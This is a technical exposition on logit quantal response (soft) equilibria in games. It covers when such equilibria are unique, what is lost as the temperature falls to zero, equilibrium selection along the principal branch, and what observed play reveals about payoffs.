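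*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) states a condition of this kind for cost matrices. Player i's costs for its actions are bᵢ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is player j's strategy. The sum includes j = i, so an action's cost may rise the more often the player uses it. Let C be the matrix with blocks Cᵢⱼ. The soft equilibrium is unique if τ is positive, each Cᵢᵢ is symmetric, and C + Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀ(C + Cᵀ)z is never negative for any vector z. The paper derives this from a theorem by Rosen on concave games, but the argument above also proves it. The payoff term is −(p − q)ᵀC(p − q), which equals −½(p − q)ᵀ(C + Cᵀ)(p − q) and so cannot be positive.

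For ordinary games the condition is very restrictive. If a player's costs don't depend on its own strategy, all the diagonal blocks Cᵢᵢ are zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with zeros on its diagonal is zero everywhere, so with two players C₁₂ = −C₂₁ᵀ, and only zero-sum games satisfy the condition. The matching-pennies game and the Stag and Hare game both fail it, although the soft equilibrium of matching pennies is unique.

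Yu, Salfity and colleagues want to design incentives, and a designer can add tolls until the condition holds. Suppose that each player in the Stag and Hare game pays a toll of three times its own probability of Stag whenever it chooses Stag, and a toll equal to its own probability of Hare whenever it chooses Hare. For a player who chooses Stag with probability x against a partner who does so with probability y, the advantage of Stag then changes from 4y − 1 to 4(y − x). The only soft equilibrium is for both to choose Stag half the time. The tolls make the equilibrium unique, but they also remove the players' reason to coordinate. An observer can't add tolls and has to take the demonstrators' payoffs as they are.

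### Networks of players

With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee a unique soft equilibrium. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has no influence and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. The Stag and Hare game with such a bystander still has three soft equilibria at τ = 0.25.

Uniqueness returns if the players interact only in pairs and their payoffs always add up to zero across all players, though not necessarily within each pair. In these pairwise games, called *polymatrix* or network games, each player chooses one action, uses it against all its neighbours, and receives the sum of what it earns against each of them. In the formula for the payoff term, uᵢ(p) and uᵢ(q) each sum to zero over the players. The mixed terms do too, which can be shown using the profile halfway between p and q. Because each pair's payoffs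 are linear in both strategies, the total payoff at the halfway profile is a quarter of the sum of the total at p, the total at q and the mixed terms. The total payoff is zero at all three profiles, so the mixed terms must also add up to zero.

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, had already proved uniqueness for a more general form of these games, in which players may have different temperatures and payoffs need only sum to zero after each player's payoff is multiplied by a fixed positive weight. They also study learners who keep a running estimate of each action's payoff and choose with the logit rule. Play converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast from any starting point where every action has positive probability, because the weighted divergence between the equilibrium and current play shrinks at a rate given by the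 same sum of divergences as in the uniqueness proof.

For the soft equilibrium to be unique, every player's temperature must be positive. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a chain of players who each want to match the next player and differ from the previous one, with a fixed action at each end. In a Nash equilibrium, the odd-numbered players choose tails, which leaves the even-numbered players indifferent, so there are infinitely many equilibria. In simulations with seven players and 100 runs, play without noise reached a different outcome in each run. When only the first three players were noisy, players 4 and 6 still had no unique outcome. When all seven were noisy, every run reached the same equilibrium.

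### Several moves, and whose entropy counts

Ma extends the network result to finite-horizon Markov games. Rewards must again come from interactions between pairs of players and sum to zero, and the state transitions must preserve the network structure. In each state, one player is drawn at random from those linked to everyone else, and only that player's action affects the next state. If no player is linked to everyone else, actions do not affect the next state.

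The proof works backwards from the last step, where each state is a one-shot zero-sum network game with a single soft equilibrium. The players' values in that equilibrium add up to zero, so the step before is also a zero-sum network game, and the same argument repeats back to the first step. With two players, the structure of the transitions doesn't matter, because every two-player game is a network game.

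Ma's values leave out future entropy, as in agent QRE. If players value their own future entropy, the values no longer add up to zero and the proof fails. So can the conclusion. Suppose that two players each choose A or B. If their choices match, they move to a second state, where each has 20 actions. If not, the game ends. All rewards are zero, so this is certainly a zero-sum game. But a player who counts its own future entropy values the second state at τ log 20, which makes the first move a coordination game. The temperature cancels in the logit equation, leaving

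x = 1/(1 + exp(−(2y − 1) log 20)),

and the same equation with x and y exchanged, where x and y are the players' probabilities of A. The solutions are for both players to choose A with probability 0.071, 0.5 or 0.929. There are therefore three soft equilibria at every positive temperature, however high. If the players ignore future entropy, or if each also subtracts the other's entropy as in the combined objective, the second state is worth nothing and the only equilibrium is for both to choose A half the time.

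The example also works when the states have the same number of actions. Each player could have 20 actions in the first state, ten counting as A and ten as B, and mismatches could lead to a state where each player has one action far better than the rest. That state has little entropy if the stakes are large relative to τ.

A game that never ends has no last step from which to work backwards, but the soft equilibrium is still unique with two players, zero-sum rewards, discounting and the combined objective. This is because changing every payoff of a one-shot game by at most ε changes its regularised min-max value by at most ε, so with a discount factor below 1 the equations for the values have only one solution. For network games with more players, Ma cites a proof that even approximating a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means roughly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in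 an arbitrary game. That result doesn't establish how many soft equilibria there are, and Ma does not analyse the infinite-horizon case.

### High temperatures in other games

In general-sum games with a single move, enough noise guarantees uniqueness whatever the payoffs, because very noisy players hardly react to each other. To find how much noise is enough, let M be the most that the other players' choices can change the advantage of one action over another, over all players and pairs of actions. The distance between two strategies of the same player is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions.

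Suppose that in two profiles each player's strategies are at most a distance d apart. With n players, the expected advantage of one action over another then differs by at most (n − 1)Md between the profiles. Under the logit rule, the probability P of any set of actions changes at a rate of at most P(1 − P)/τ per unit of advantage. Since P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, the logit responses to the two profiles are at most

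(n − 1)M/(4τ) × d

apart. If τ is above (n − 1)M/4, the logit map therefore brings any two profiles closer together. Such a map is called a *contraction*. Two different soft equilibria would have to stay the same distance apart under the map, which is impossible, so there is only one. Repeated logit responses also converge to it from any starting point.

Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove a corresponding result for games between large populations. With enough noise, there is a single logit equilibrium, and gradual adjustment always leads to it. They also show that at low noise, there is a logit equilibrium near every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching), and play returns to this logit equilibrium after a small disturbance. A game with two strict Nash equilibria therefore has at least two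 soft equilibria at low temperatures.

The contraction condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the matching-pennies game, Column's choice changes Row's advantage from playing Top by 10, so contraction guarantees uniqueness only above τ = 2.5, although the soft equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature. Cianfanelli and Como identify another class of games with a unique equilibrium at every noise level. It includes some traffic networks whose drivers differ in how they value the costs of a road. These networks consist of groups of parallel roads joined end to end.

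### Thresholds in the Stag and Hare game

If the players choose Stag with probabilities x and y, the logit equations for the running example are

x = g(y) and y = g(x), where g(q) = 1/(1 + exp(−(4q − 1)/τ)).

There can be no equilibrium in which the players behave differently. The function g is increasing, because Stag becomes more attractive when the partner chooses it more often. If x were greater than y, then g(x) would be greater than g(y), which means that y would be greater than x. Every soft equilibrium therefore solves the single equation

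p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 1)/τ)).

The partner's choice changes the advantage of Stag from −1 to 3, so M is 4, and contraction guarantees uniqueness above τ = 1. The actual threshold is much lower. Solving the equation for the temperature gives

τ = (4p − 1)/log(p/(1 − p)),

so each value of p is an equilibrium at one temperature at most. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the numerator is positive and the logarithm negative, so no positive temperature fits. As p goes from 1/2 to 1, the temperature falls steadily from infinity to zero, which means that there is exactly one equilibrium in this range at every temperature. As p goes from 0 to 1/4, the temperature rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.279, at p ≈ 0.075, and then falls back to zero. Below that maximum there are two further equilibria, in which the players mostly choose Hare.

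| τ | Probability of Stag in each soft equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 0.3 | 0.99995 |
| 0.25 | 0.028, 0.133, 0.99999 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.218, almost 1 |

At τ = 0.25, if a partner chooses Stag with probability 0.028, the expected payoff from Stag minus that from Hare is about −0.89. Dividing this difference by the temperature gives −3.55, and the logit response is again to choose Stag with probability 0.028, so this is a soft equilibrium. If the players respond to each other repeatedly, this probability converges to 0.028 when it starts below 0.133 and to 0.99999 when it starts above.

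### Noise can create equilibria

The gap between 0.279 and 1 suggests that the contraction bound is crude, but small changes to the game can close most of it. Suppose that Hare appears three times on the menu, for instance because there are three equally good places to hunt hares and any two hunters of hares still get 1 each. M is still 4. The equation for the probability of Stag becomes

p = 1/(1 + 3 exp(−(4p − 1)/τ)).

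At τ = 1/log 3 (about 0.91), the game with copied options has three soft equilibria, at exactly 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, while the original game has only one. Copying an option thus affects the number of equilibria as well as how often people choose that option.

A game can have several soft equilibria even when its Nash equilibrium is unique. Suppose that each player has one good action, with payoff 5 if the other player also takes it and 1 if not, and 27 bad actions, whose payoff is always 0. The good action is strictly dominant, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to take it. At τ = 1/log 3, however, there are again three soft equilibria, in which each player takes the good action with the same probability, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If one player often errs, the good action is worth less to the other, who then often errs too because there are 27 bad actions.

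### Large populations and an entropy weight of 1

The uniqueness condition for mean field games has the same form. Chen and colleagues credit it to Cui and Koeppl (2021), who showed that a soft equilibrium exists for every positive entropy weight if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the population. Cui and Koeppl guaranteed uniqueness only if the weight is large relative to the rewards.

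At lower weights there may be several equilibria. Suppose everyone starts in the centre and moves to a Stag camp or a Hare camp. If a share x of the population is in the Stag camp, each person there receives 3x and each person in the Hare camp receives 1 − x. In a soft equilibrium, x satisfies the same equation as p in the two-player game, so the population has three soft equilibria at an entropy weight of 0.25.

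Chen and colleagues set the weight to 1 "without loss of generality" by rescaling the rewards. This leaves behaviour unchanged but turns the condition on the temperature into a condition on the size of the rewards. The Stag and Hare game with payoffs of 3 and 1 at τ = 0.25 is equivalent to one with payoffs of 12 and 4 at τ = 1, which also has three soft equilibria. At τ = 1, with the payoffs in a ratio of three to one, the equilibrium is unique only if the payoff when both choose Stag is below about 10.8.

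Chen and colleagues then assume that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium. With a weight of 1, this is an assumption about rewards the observer does not yet know. An algorithm that freely adjusts its reward estimates may also move from a region with one equilibrium to a region with several.

### A claim of uniqueness for general-sum games

Freihaut and Ramponi make a stronger claim. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, they describe entropy-regularised Markov games as yielding a unique equilibrium. In the main text, they repeat this for general-sum games and present it as the solution to the problem of several Nash equilibria. An earlier version, from February 2025, uses the phrase "guaranteeing uniqueness". None of these statements requires the temperature, which they call λ, to exceed any threshold.

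The paper cites Leonardos and colleagues for support. Their proof that a soft equilibrium exists covers arbitrary network games, but their uniqueness theorem covers only one-shot network games with weighted zero-sum payoffs, not general-sum or Markov games. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (2022) and Ma both cite the theorem only for zero-sum network games.

Freihaut and Ramponi's own example refutes the claim as stated. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 and λ = 0.25 for both players, the Stag and Hare game has the three soft equilibria in the table. It becomes an infinite Markov game if the players repeat it forever in a single state. Their actions don't affect the future, so playing the same one of the three every round is a soft equilibrium of the repeated game.

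The February version uses different temperatures for the two players in this game, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, and gives their probabilities of Stag as 0.78 and 0.89. These figures fit temperatures of 2 and 1, so the calculation appears to use λ₁ as an inverse temperature. At 0.5 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.996 and 0.952. The soft equilibrium is unique for both pairs of temperatures, so checking uniqueness would not reveal the discrepancy.

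The uniqueness claim becomes correct if λ is above a bound that depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the number of players. As λ increases, play in every state approaches uniform choice. Players in Freihaut and Ramponi's framework have the same actions in every state, so their future entropy also becomes nearly the same everywhere, and the contraction argument applies. Restricting the claim to zero-sum rewards would not be enough, because each player values their own future entropy, as in the example with A and B. Freihaut and Ramponi's formula for the rewards that fit an observed equilibrium does not depend on uniqueness, since it uses only the logit equations, which hold at every soft equilibrium.

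## What is lost as rationality approaches the exact limit

Lowering the temperature τ brings players closer to exact optimality, but in many games it also puts τ below the threshold for a unique soft equilibrium. At τ = 0 the entropy term vanishes, leaving the Nash equilibrium and the problems that led researchers to replace it. At very low temperatures, every soft equilibrium is close to some Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria have no soft equilibrium near them.

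### Every limit is a Nash equilibrium

The comparison with ε-equilibrium showed that a player with N actions in a one-shot soft equilibrium earns on average within τ log N of the best attainable payoff, because the entropy term is at most τ log N. With ten actions and τ = 0.01, the average loss is at most 0.023.

The actual loss is usually smaller than the bound of τ log N, where N is the number of actions. A player with two actions whose payoffs differ by d loses d/(1 + exp(d/τ)) on average, which is at most 0.28τ, compared with a bound of 0.69τ. The loss is greatest when d is about 1.28τ, because mistakes matter little when d is smaller and are rare when it is larger. In a discounted Markov game where the players' objectives include future entropy, the same argument gives a bound of τ log N/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99.

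Consider any sequence of temperatures falling to zero, with one soft equilibrium at each temperature. Strategy profiles form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile p\*. If a player could gain g > 0 by deviating from p\*, then, because expected payoffs vary continuously with the strategies, the player could gain at least g/2 by deviating from any soft equilibrium far enough along the subsequence. This contradicts the bound once τ log N is below g/2, so p\* is a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved this when they introduced the quantal response equilibrium, and noted that the limits form only a subset of the Nash equilibria.

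### Nash equilibria that soft play never approaches

A game with a single good outcome shows how a Nash equilibrium can fall outside this subset.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns q from Top and 0 from Bottom. A logit player in Row's position therefore chooses Top at least half the time at every temperature τ, and Column likewise chooses Left at least half the time. Since q is at least 1/2, Top is better than Bottom by at least 1/2, and Row plays it with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(−1/(2τ))), which tends to 1 as τ approaches 0. The same bound holds for Left, so all soft equilibria of this game converge to Top and Left.

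Bottom is *weakly dominated*, meaning it is never better for Row than Top and sometimes worse. It is as good as Top only if Column never plays Left, but in a soft equilibrium every action has positive probability.

Weakly dominated actions can survive in the limit. For example, suppose Top gives Row 1 whatever Column does, while Bottom gives Row 1 against Left and 0 against Right. Column gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever Row does. At τ = 0.1, Column plays Right about 4.5 times in 100,000, so Top is better by only 0.000045. This difference is so small compared with τ that Row plays Top with probability 0.5001. As τ goes to zero, the probability that Row plays Bottom, the weakly dominated action, approaches one half. Selten's trembling-hand perfection excludes this outcome, because any tremble towards Right makes Top the only best reply. A method for finding perfect equilibria therefore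 can't rely on the ordinary logit equilibrium.

Strict Nash equilibria are safe, since each has a soft equilibrium near it at low noise, as Cianfanelli and Como's earlier result implies.

### Limits need not be uniform over the best actions

Papers often describe the limit as uniform choice among the best actions. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe the limit of the equilibrium policy this way in *EvoQRE*, a framework for simulating traffic around self-driving cars. The description is correct for a logit response to fixed strategies, the case Cianfanelli and Como prove. In an equilibrium, though, the other players' strategies change with the temperature, and so do the payoff differences between actions.

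The matching-pennies game in which one match pays Row 9 has a single Nash equilibrium, where Column is indifferent but plays Left only 10% of the time. Its soft equilibria converge to that frequency:

| τ | Top | Left | Advantage of Right over Left | Advantage divided by τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.104 | 0.215 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 2.20 |
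| Limit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.20 |

Under the logit rule, Right is nine times as likely as Left if its payoff advantage is τ log 9, or about 2.2τ. The advantage can therefore shrink to zero in proportion to τ while the probabilities remain unequal, which is how mixed equilibria can remain in the limit. The probabilities of two actions become equal if the payoff gap between them shrinks faster than τ, and the worse action's probability goes to zero if the gap shrinks more slowly or not at all.

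Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, find all the limits of soft equilibria in a game with infinitely many Nash equilibria. Three players each choose one of two roads and prefer the less crowded one. If one player always takes the first road and another always takes the second, the third has to share a road either way, so any probability r of taking the first road gives a Nash equilibrium. Of these equilibria, only those with r equal to 0, 1/2 or 1 are limits of soft equilibria. The only other limit is the equilibrium in which all three players choose each road with probability 1/2. Counting every assignment of players to roles gives 13 limits in total.

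Most values of r are unreachable because the other two players err so rarely. If r stays strictly between 0 and 1, their error probabilities fall exponentially in 1/τ. The third player's payoff gap comes only from these errors, so it shrinks much faster than τ, and r must tend to 1/2.

### Approximating all games at once

Even if soft play never approaches an equilibrium in one game, it may do so in a game with almost the same payoffs. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (Solan and Solan, 2019) therefore considers all games with the same players and actions together. The *graph* of the Nash equilibrium is the set of all pairs of a payoff function and one of its Nash equilibria, and the logit graph is defined in the same way. The paper proves that the logit graph is a smooth surface, or manifold, with as many dimensions as the game has payoffs. As τ goes to zero, the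 logit graph approximates the Nash graph uniformly, so for any tolerance, a single temperature is low enough for all these games.

The theorem is compatible with unreachable equilibria because the approximating pair may contain a slightly different game. Suppose Bottom and Right together give both players 0.1 instead of 0. At τ = 0.01, the new game has a soft equilibrium in which the players choose Top and Left with probability 0.00005 each. A closer approximation needs a smaller added payoff and a much lower temperature.

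The proof encodes both kinds of pair in the same way, by adding each action's probability to its expected payoff. These sums determine both the payoffs and the probabilities. For example, if a player's two actions have the codes 1.5 and 1.2, a Nash equilibrium gives both actions a payoff of 0.85, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. A soft equilibrium at τ = 0.1 with the same codes has payoffs of about 0.875 and 0.825, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Solan and Solan show that the two sets of payoffs and probabilities converge as τ approaches 0, at a rate that does not depend on the codes. Their motive was mathematical, since many topological theorems apply only to smooth surfaces and the Nash graph is not smooth.

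### The path from uniform play

When several Nash equilibria are limits of soft equilibria, the soft equilibria also provide a way to choose one. At very high temperatures there is a single soft equilibrium, close to uniform play. The path from there towards τ = 0 is called the *principal branch*, and the Nash equilibrium at its end is the *limiting logit equilibrium*. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the limiting logit equilibrium is unique in almost all games.

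In almost all games, the solutions of the logit equations form smooth curves that never cross and never stop at a finite λ = 1/τ. The curve that starts at λ = 0, called the principal branch, can't return to λ = 0 because uniform play is the only solution there, so it must continue to infinite λ. Any other curve is either a closed loop or has both ends at infinite λ. In the Stag and Hare game, the principal branch leads to both players choosing Stag. A separate curve connects the mixed equilibrium to the one in which both choose Hare, and turns back at τ = 0.279.

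The exceptions are games whose payoffs coincide exactly. If coordinating on Stag and coordinating on Hare each gave both players a payoff of 1, the path would start at equal probabilities and fork at τ = 0.5, with one branch leading to each of the three Nash equilibria. Any small difference between the two payoffs breaks up the fork and leaves a single principal branch.

Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, shows that a large class of response functions, not only the logit, generically gives a unique path from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium. Different response functions may lead to different equilibria.

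### Where the temperature must rise

The principal branch is continuous, but the temperature need not fall all the way along it. Consider the version of the Stag and Hare game with three equally good places to hunt hares, and let both choosing Stag pay 3.1. Uniform play then gives Stag a probability of 1/4. The path passes through these points, in this order:

| τ | Probability of Stag |
|---|---|
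| infinite | 0.25 |
| 1.029 | 0.27 |
| 0.904 | 0.33 |
| 0.956 | 0.50 |
| 0.971 | 0.615 |
| 0.816 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 |

At the first turning point, τ = 0.904, the temperature has to rise again for play to stay on the path. A program that only lowers the temperature cannot follow the path past this point, and the nearest remaining equilibrium gives Stag a probability of about 0.82. In this game that equilibrium is on a later part of the same path, but in other games it could be on a different curve that leads to a different Nash equilibrium.

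Turocy's *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences* shows how to trace such curves numerically. The game theory software Gambit uses a procedure based on his work. The procedure predicts the next point from the direction of the curve, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. Gambit stops when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the range of payoffs by deviating, a rule that directly applies the idea behind the payoff bound.

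Games with many moves need a more compact description than the ordinary logit equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each of a player's complete plans. A player with 20 decision points and two actions at each has over a million plans. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, instead uses sequences of a player's own actions. The same player has only 41 sequences, and their number grows linearly with the total number of actions at the decision points.

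Games with many players are harder still. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2022) alternates between lowering the temperature and solving for the new equilibrium, using sampled outcomes rather than the full table of payoffs. It approximates equilibria of games with up to seven players and 21 actions each, or about 1.8 billion outcomes. Its convergence proof assumes exact gradients and a path without turning points. The paper cites Turocy's result that turning points cannot occur above some temperature, but they may occur below it.

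### Which equilibrium the path selects

In the running example the path leads to the outcome that is best for both players. Now suppose that Hare pays 3 whatever the other player does, and Stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner chooses Hare with probability h, Hare's advantage over Stag is 3 − 4(1 − h) = 4h − 1. In the running example, Stag's advantage has the same form, with the probability of Stag in place of h. Hare therefore has the probabilities that Stag had there, 0.718 at τ = 2 and 0.941 at τ = 1, and the path leads to both players choosing Hare. Each then earns 3, although each would earn 4 if both chose Stag. The logit equations contain only the differences between a player's own payoffs, so a benefit to the other player has no effect.

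Game theorists call the equilibrium where both players choose Stag *payoff-dominant* and the one where both choose Hare *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium uses the action that does better against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. The principal branch always leads to this equilibrium. Players on the branch start with a slight preference for the risk-dominant action, and that preference could reverse only if the branch passed through equal probabilities. Equal probabilities cannot be a soft equilibrium, because the risk-dominant action is strictly better there.

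Turocy extends the result to all 2×2 games under a monotonicity condition. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) gives conditions on the payoffs under which the selected equilibrium does not depend on the form of the noise. It assumes that all players share a response function that depends only on payoff differences and ignores action labels.

Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that the path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in general. It can fail to do so if the players have unequal stakes, as in this game:

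| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 45 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 4, 55 |

In an asymmetric game, risk dominance compares the products of the two players' losses from deviating. Top and Left are risk-dominant here because 6 × 45 is more than 4 × 55. Against random play, Row prefers Top by 1 and Column prefers Right by 5. Because Column's payoffs are larger, Column responds more strongly at a given temperature. At τ = 12.3, Column plays Left only 40% of the time, which leaves Row indifferent. Below that temperature, Row prefers Bottom, each player's choice reinforces the other's, and the path ends at Bottom and Right.

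If we divide Column's payoffs by ten, the path leads to Top and Left instead. The Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium don't change, since neither depends on the units of a player's payoffs. The limiting logit equilibrium does depend on them, because it applies one temperature to both players, and dividing Column's payoffs by ten has the same effect as giving Column a temperature ten times higher.

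The equilibrium selected also depends on the form of the noise. In a variant that Zhang and Hofbauer call the logarithmic game, the path selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the payoffs. For the payoffs in the table, the sums are 9.16 for Top and Left and 9.42 for Bottom and Right, so the path again selects Bottom and Right rather than the risk-dominant equilibrium.

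### Whether the selection predicts behaviour

The principal branch is a sequence of equilibria at different temperatures, and real players need not have passed through any of them. It could describe people who begin by choosing almost at random and become more precise so slowly that their behaviour always has time to settle. But this description fails at a turning point, where people who only become more precise cannot stay on the branch. Players who inherit a convention, or who talk before they play, may start near a different equilibrium and stay there.

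*Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment with a 2×2 coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding action. In a symmetric game, the path would lead to that equilibrium. The observed share would fit a soft equilibrium with a very high temperature, but not the limit.

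Assuming that players reach the limiting logit equilibrium can distort inferred payoffs. Suppose that two players always choose Stag in the game where Hare pays a sure 3 and both choosing Stag pays 4. An observer who knows the payoff of Hare and makes this assumption will conclude that both choosing Stag pays more than 6, because only then is Stag the better reply to random play.

### What disappears at zero temperature

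The soft equilibrium has several properties that the Nash equilibrium lacks, and they disappear for different reasons.

| Property at positive τ | At τ = 0 | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A single best response | Ties allow many | The objective becomes linear in the player's strategy |
| Responses change smoothly with payoffs | Responses jump at ties | The maximum slope, 1/(4τ) for two actions, becomes infinite |
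| Every action has positive probability | Worse actions have probability zero | exp(−d/τ) tends to zero for any fixed payoff gap d |
| A single equilibrium in zero-sum and monotone games | There may be many | The entropy term that separates equilibria vanishes |
| Repeated responses converge quickly if τ is high enough | No general guarantee | Players react too strongly to each other |

Some of these properties lose their practical value well before τ reaches zero. At τ = 0.01, the probability of an action changes at a rate of 25 per unit of payoff when payoffs are exactly tied, but at a rate of only 0.0045 when they differ by 0.1. A program that learns payoffs by gradient methods would therefore receive almost no signal over most of the range and a very large one near ties. An action that is worse by 1 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the probability falls to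 about 1 in 10⁴³, so an observer will never see the action in practice.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the single soft equilibrium converges to the Nash equilibrium with the greatest total entropy. To see why, let (μ, ν) be the soft equilibrium, (μ\*, ν\*) any Nash equilibrium, Q the matrix of Row's payoffs and V the value of the game, which is Row's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Each player's soft strategy is optimal in the regularised game, and each Nash strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, so

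μᵀQν + τH(μ) ≥ μ\*ᵀQν + τH(μ\*) ≥ V + τH(μ\*),

μᵀQν − τH(ν) ≤ μᵀQν\* − τH(ν\*) ≤ V − τH(ν\*).

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by τ shows that H(μ) + H(ν) is at least H(μ\*) + H(ν\*). This holds at every positive temperature, so the limiting equilibrium has at least as much total entropy as any other Nash equilibrium. At τ = 0, nothing in the players' objectives favours that equilibrium over the others.

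Fast computation is lost before the temperature reaches zero. In the Stag and Hare game at τ = 2, each round of logit responses at least halves the distance to the equilibrium, but at τ = 1 the contraction argument no longer guarantees any progress. Entropy can't make hard games easy to solve at low temperatures. By the payoff bound, a soft equilibrium at τ = ε/log N is also an ε-equilibrium, so any method that found these soft equilibria quickly in all games would find ε-equilibria just as quickly.

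Low temperatures also make sampling less reliable. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, Row has three actions and Column chooses between two at random. Row's first action always yields 0, the second yields 1 or −2, and the third yields −2 or 1, depending on Column's choice. The first action is best on average, but a program that picks the best reply to one sampled action of Column's never chooses it. The logit response to each sample gives it an average probability of 0.26 at τ = 1. Gemp and colleagues report 0.42 for τ = 10, but the formula gives 0.34, just above the 1/3 of uniform choice. A higher temperature reduces the sampling bias here mainly by making the program's choices nearly uniform.

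### Near-optimality against guaranteed uniqueness

The payoff bound and the contraction argument together specify the trade-off. Consider a one-shot game with n players, each with at most N actions. As before, M is the most that the other players' choices can change the advantage of one action over another.

- If τ is at most ε/log N, every soft equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium.
- If τ is above (n − 1)M/4, there is exactly one soft equilibrium.

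A temperature can satisfy both conditions only if ε is greater than (n − 1)M log N/4. In the Stag and Hare game, this means accepting a possible loss of 0.69 where the highest payoff is 3. Exact optimality requires τ = 0, where the equilibrium may not be unique. Guaranteeing uniqueness for every game with a given M requires a high temperature, and behaviour may then be far from optimal.

These are guarantees for whole classes of games, and the results for a particular game may be better. At τ = 1 the average player in the Stag and Hare game loses only about 0.16 by not always choosing Stag. In the matching-pennies game at τ = 2.5, the contraction threshold, Column plays Left 44% of the time instead of the 10% in the Nash equilibrium. A modeller can reduce this bias by lowering τ, because the game has a unique soft equilibrium at every positive temperature, as do zero-sum and monotone games.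 In a game with two or more strict Nash equilibria, lowering τ eventually destroys uniqueness, because each strict equilibrium has its own soft equilibrium nearby once the temperature is low enough.

The conflict can disappear if players also make errors in their beliefs. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies large populations in which each player observes the actions of k randomly chosen others and gives a logit response to that sample. If one action in a two-action coordination game is the best reply whenever at least a fraction 1/k of the population takes it, the game has a single equilibrium at every positive temperature. This equilibrium converges to the risk-dominant one as the temperature falls to zero.

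The Stag and Hare game meets this condition with samples of two, since Stag is the better reply if more than a quarter of the others choose it. Suppose almost everybody chooses Hare at τ = 0.1 and a few choose Stag by mistake. A player who sees one Stag in a sample of two will almost certainly choose Stag. The chance of seeing one is about twice the share of players who choose Stag, so this share roughly doubles each round until nearly everybody chooses Stag. With full information, the players would ignore such a small share, and the population could settle on Hare. Osawa's model has a unique equilibrium at low temperatures because it excludes that outcome, so it can't describe a population that has settled on Hare.

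## What soft equilibrium play reveals about payoffs

Exactly optimal players show an observer which actions are best but not by how much. Players in a soft equilibrium make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, so an observer can use the frequencies of their mistakes to infer the sizes of the payoff differences. However, quite different games can produce the same frequencies.

### What a single Nash equilibrium leaves open

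Suppose two players always choose Stag, and the observer assumes they are in a Nash equilibrium. For each player, the payoff from Stag must then be at least as high as the payoff from Hare when the partner chooses Stag. The observer learns nothing about the payoff from either action when the partner chooses Hare, because neither player ever chooses it.

The *feasible reward set* contains every payoff function under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi give two members of this set for players who both choose Stag:

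| Row's and Column's actions | Running example | First feasible game | Second feasible game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first feasible game, Stag is better whatever the other player does, so the players don't need to coordinate. In the second, the players must above all avoid both choosing Hare. This second game has two pure equilibria that the running example lacks, in which one player chooses Stag and the other chooses Hare.

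Two numbers per player are enough to tell such games apart. Let α be how much more a player gets from Stag than from Hare when their partner chooses Stag, and β how much more they get from Hare than from Stag when their partner chooses Hare. In the running example, α is 3 and β is 1. If both are positive, each player wants to match the other. If α is positive and β is negative, Stag is dominant. If both are negative, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Two players who always choose Stag reveal only that α is not negative.

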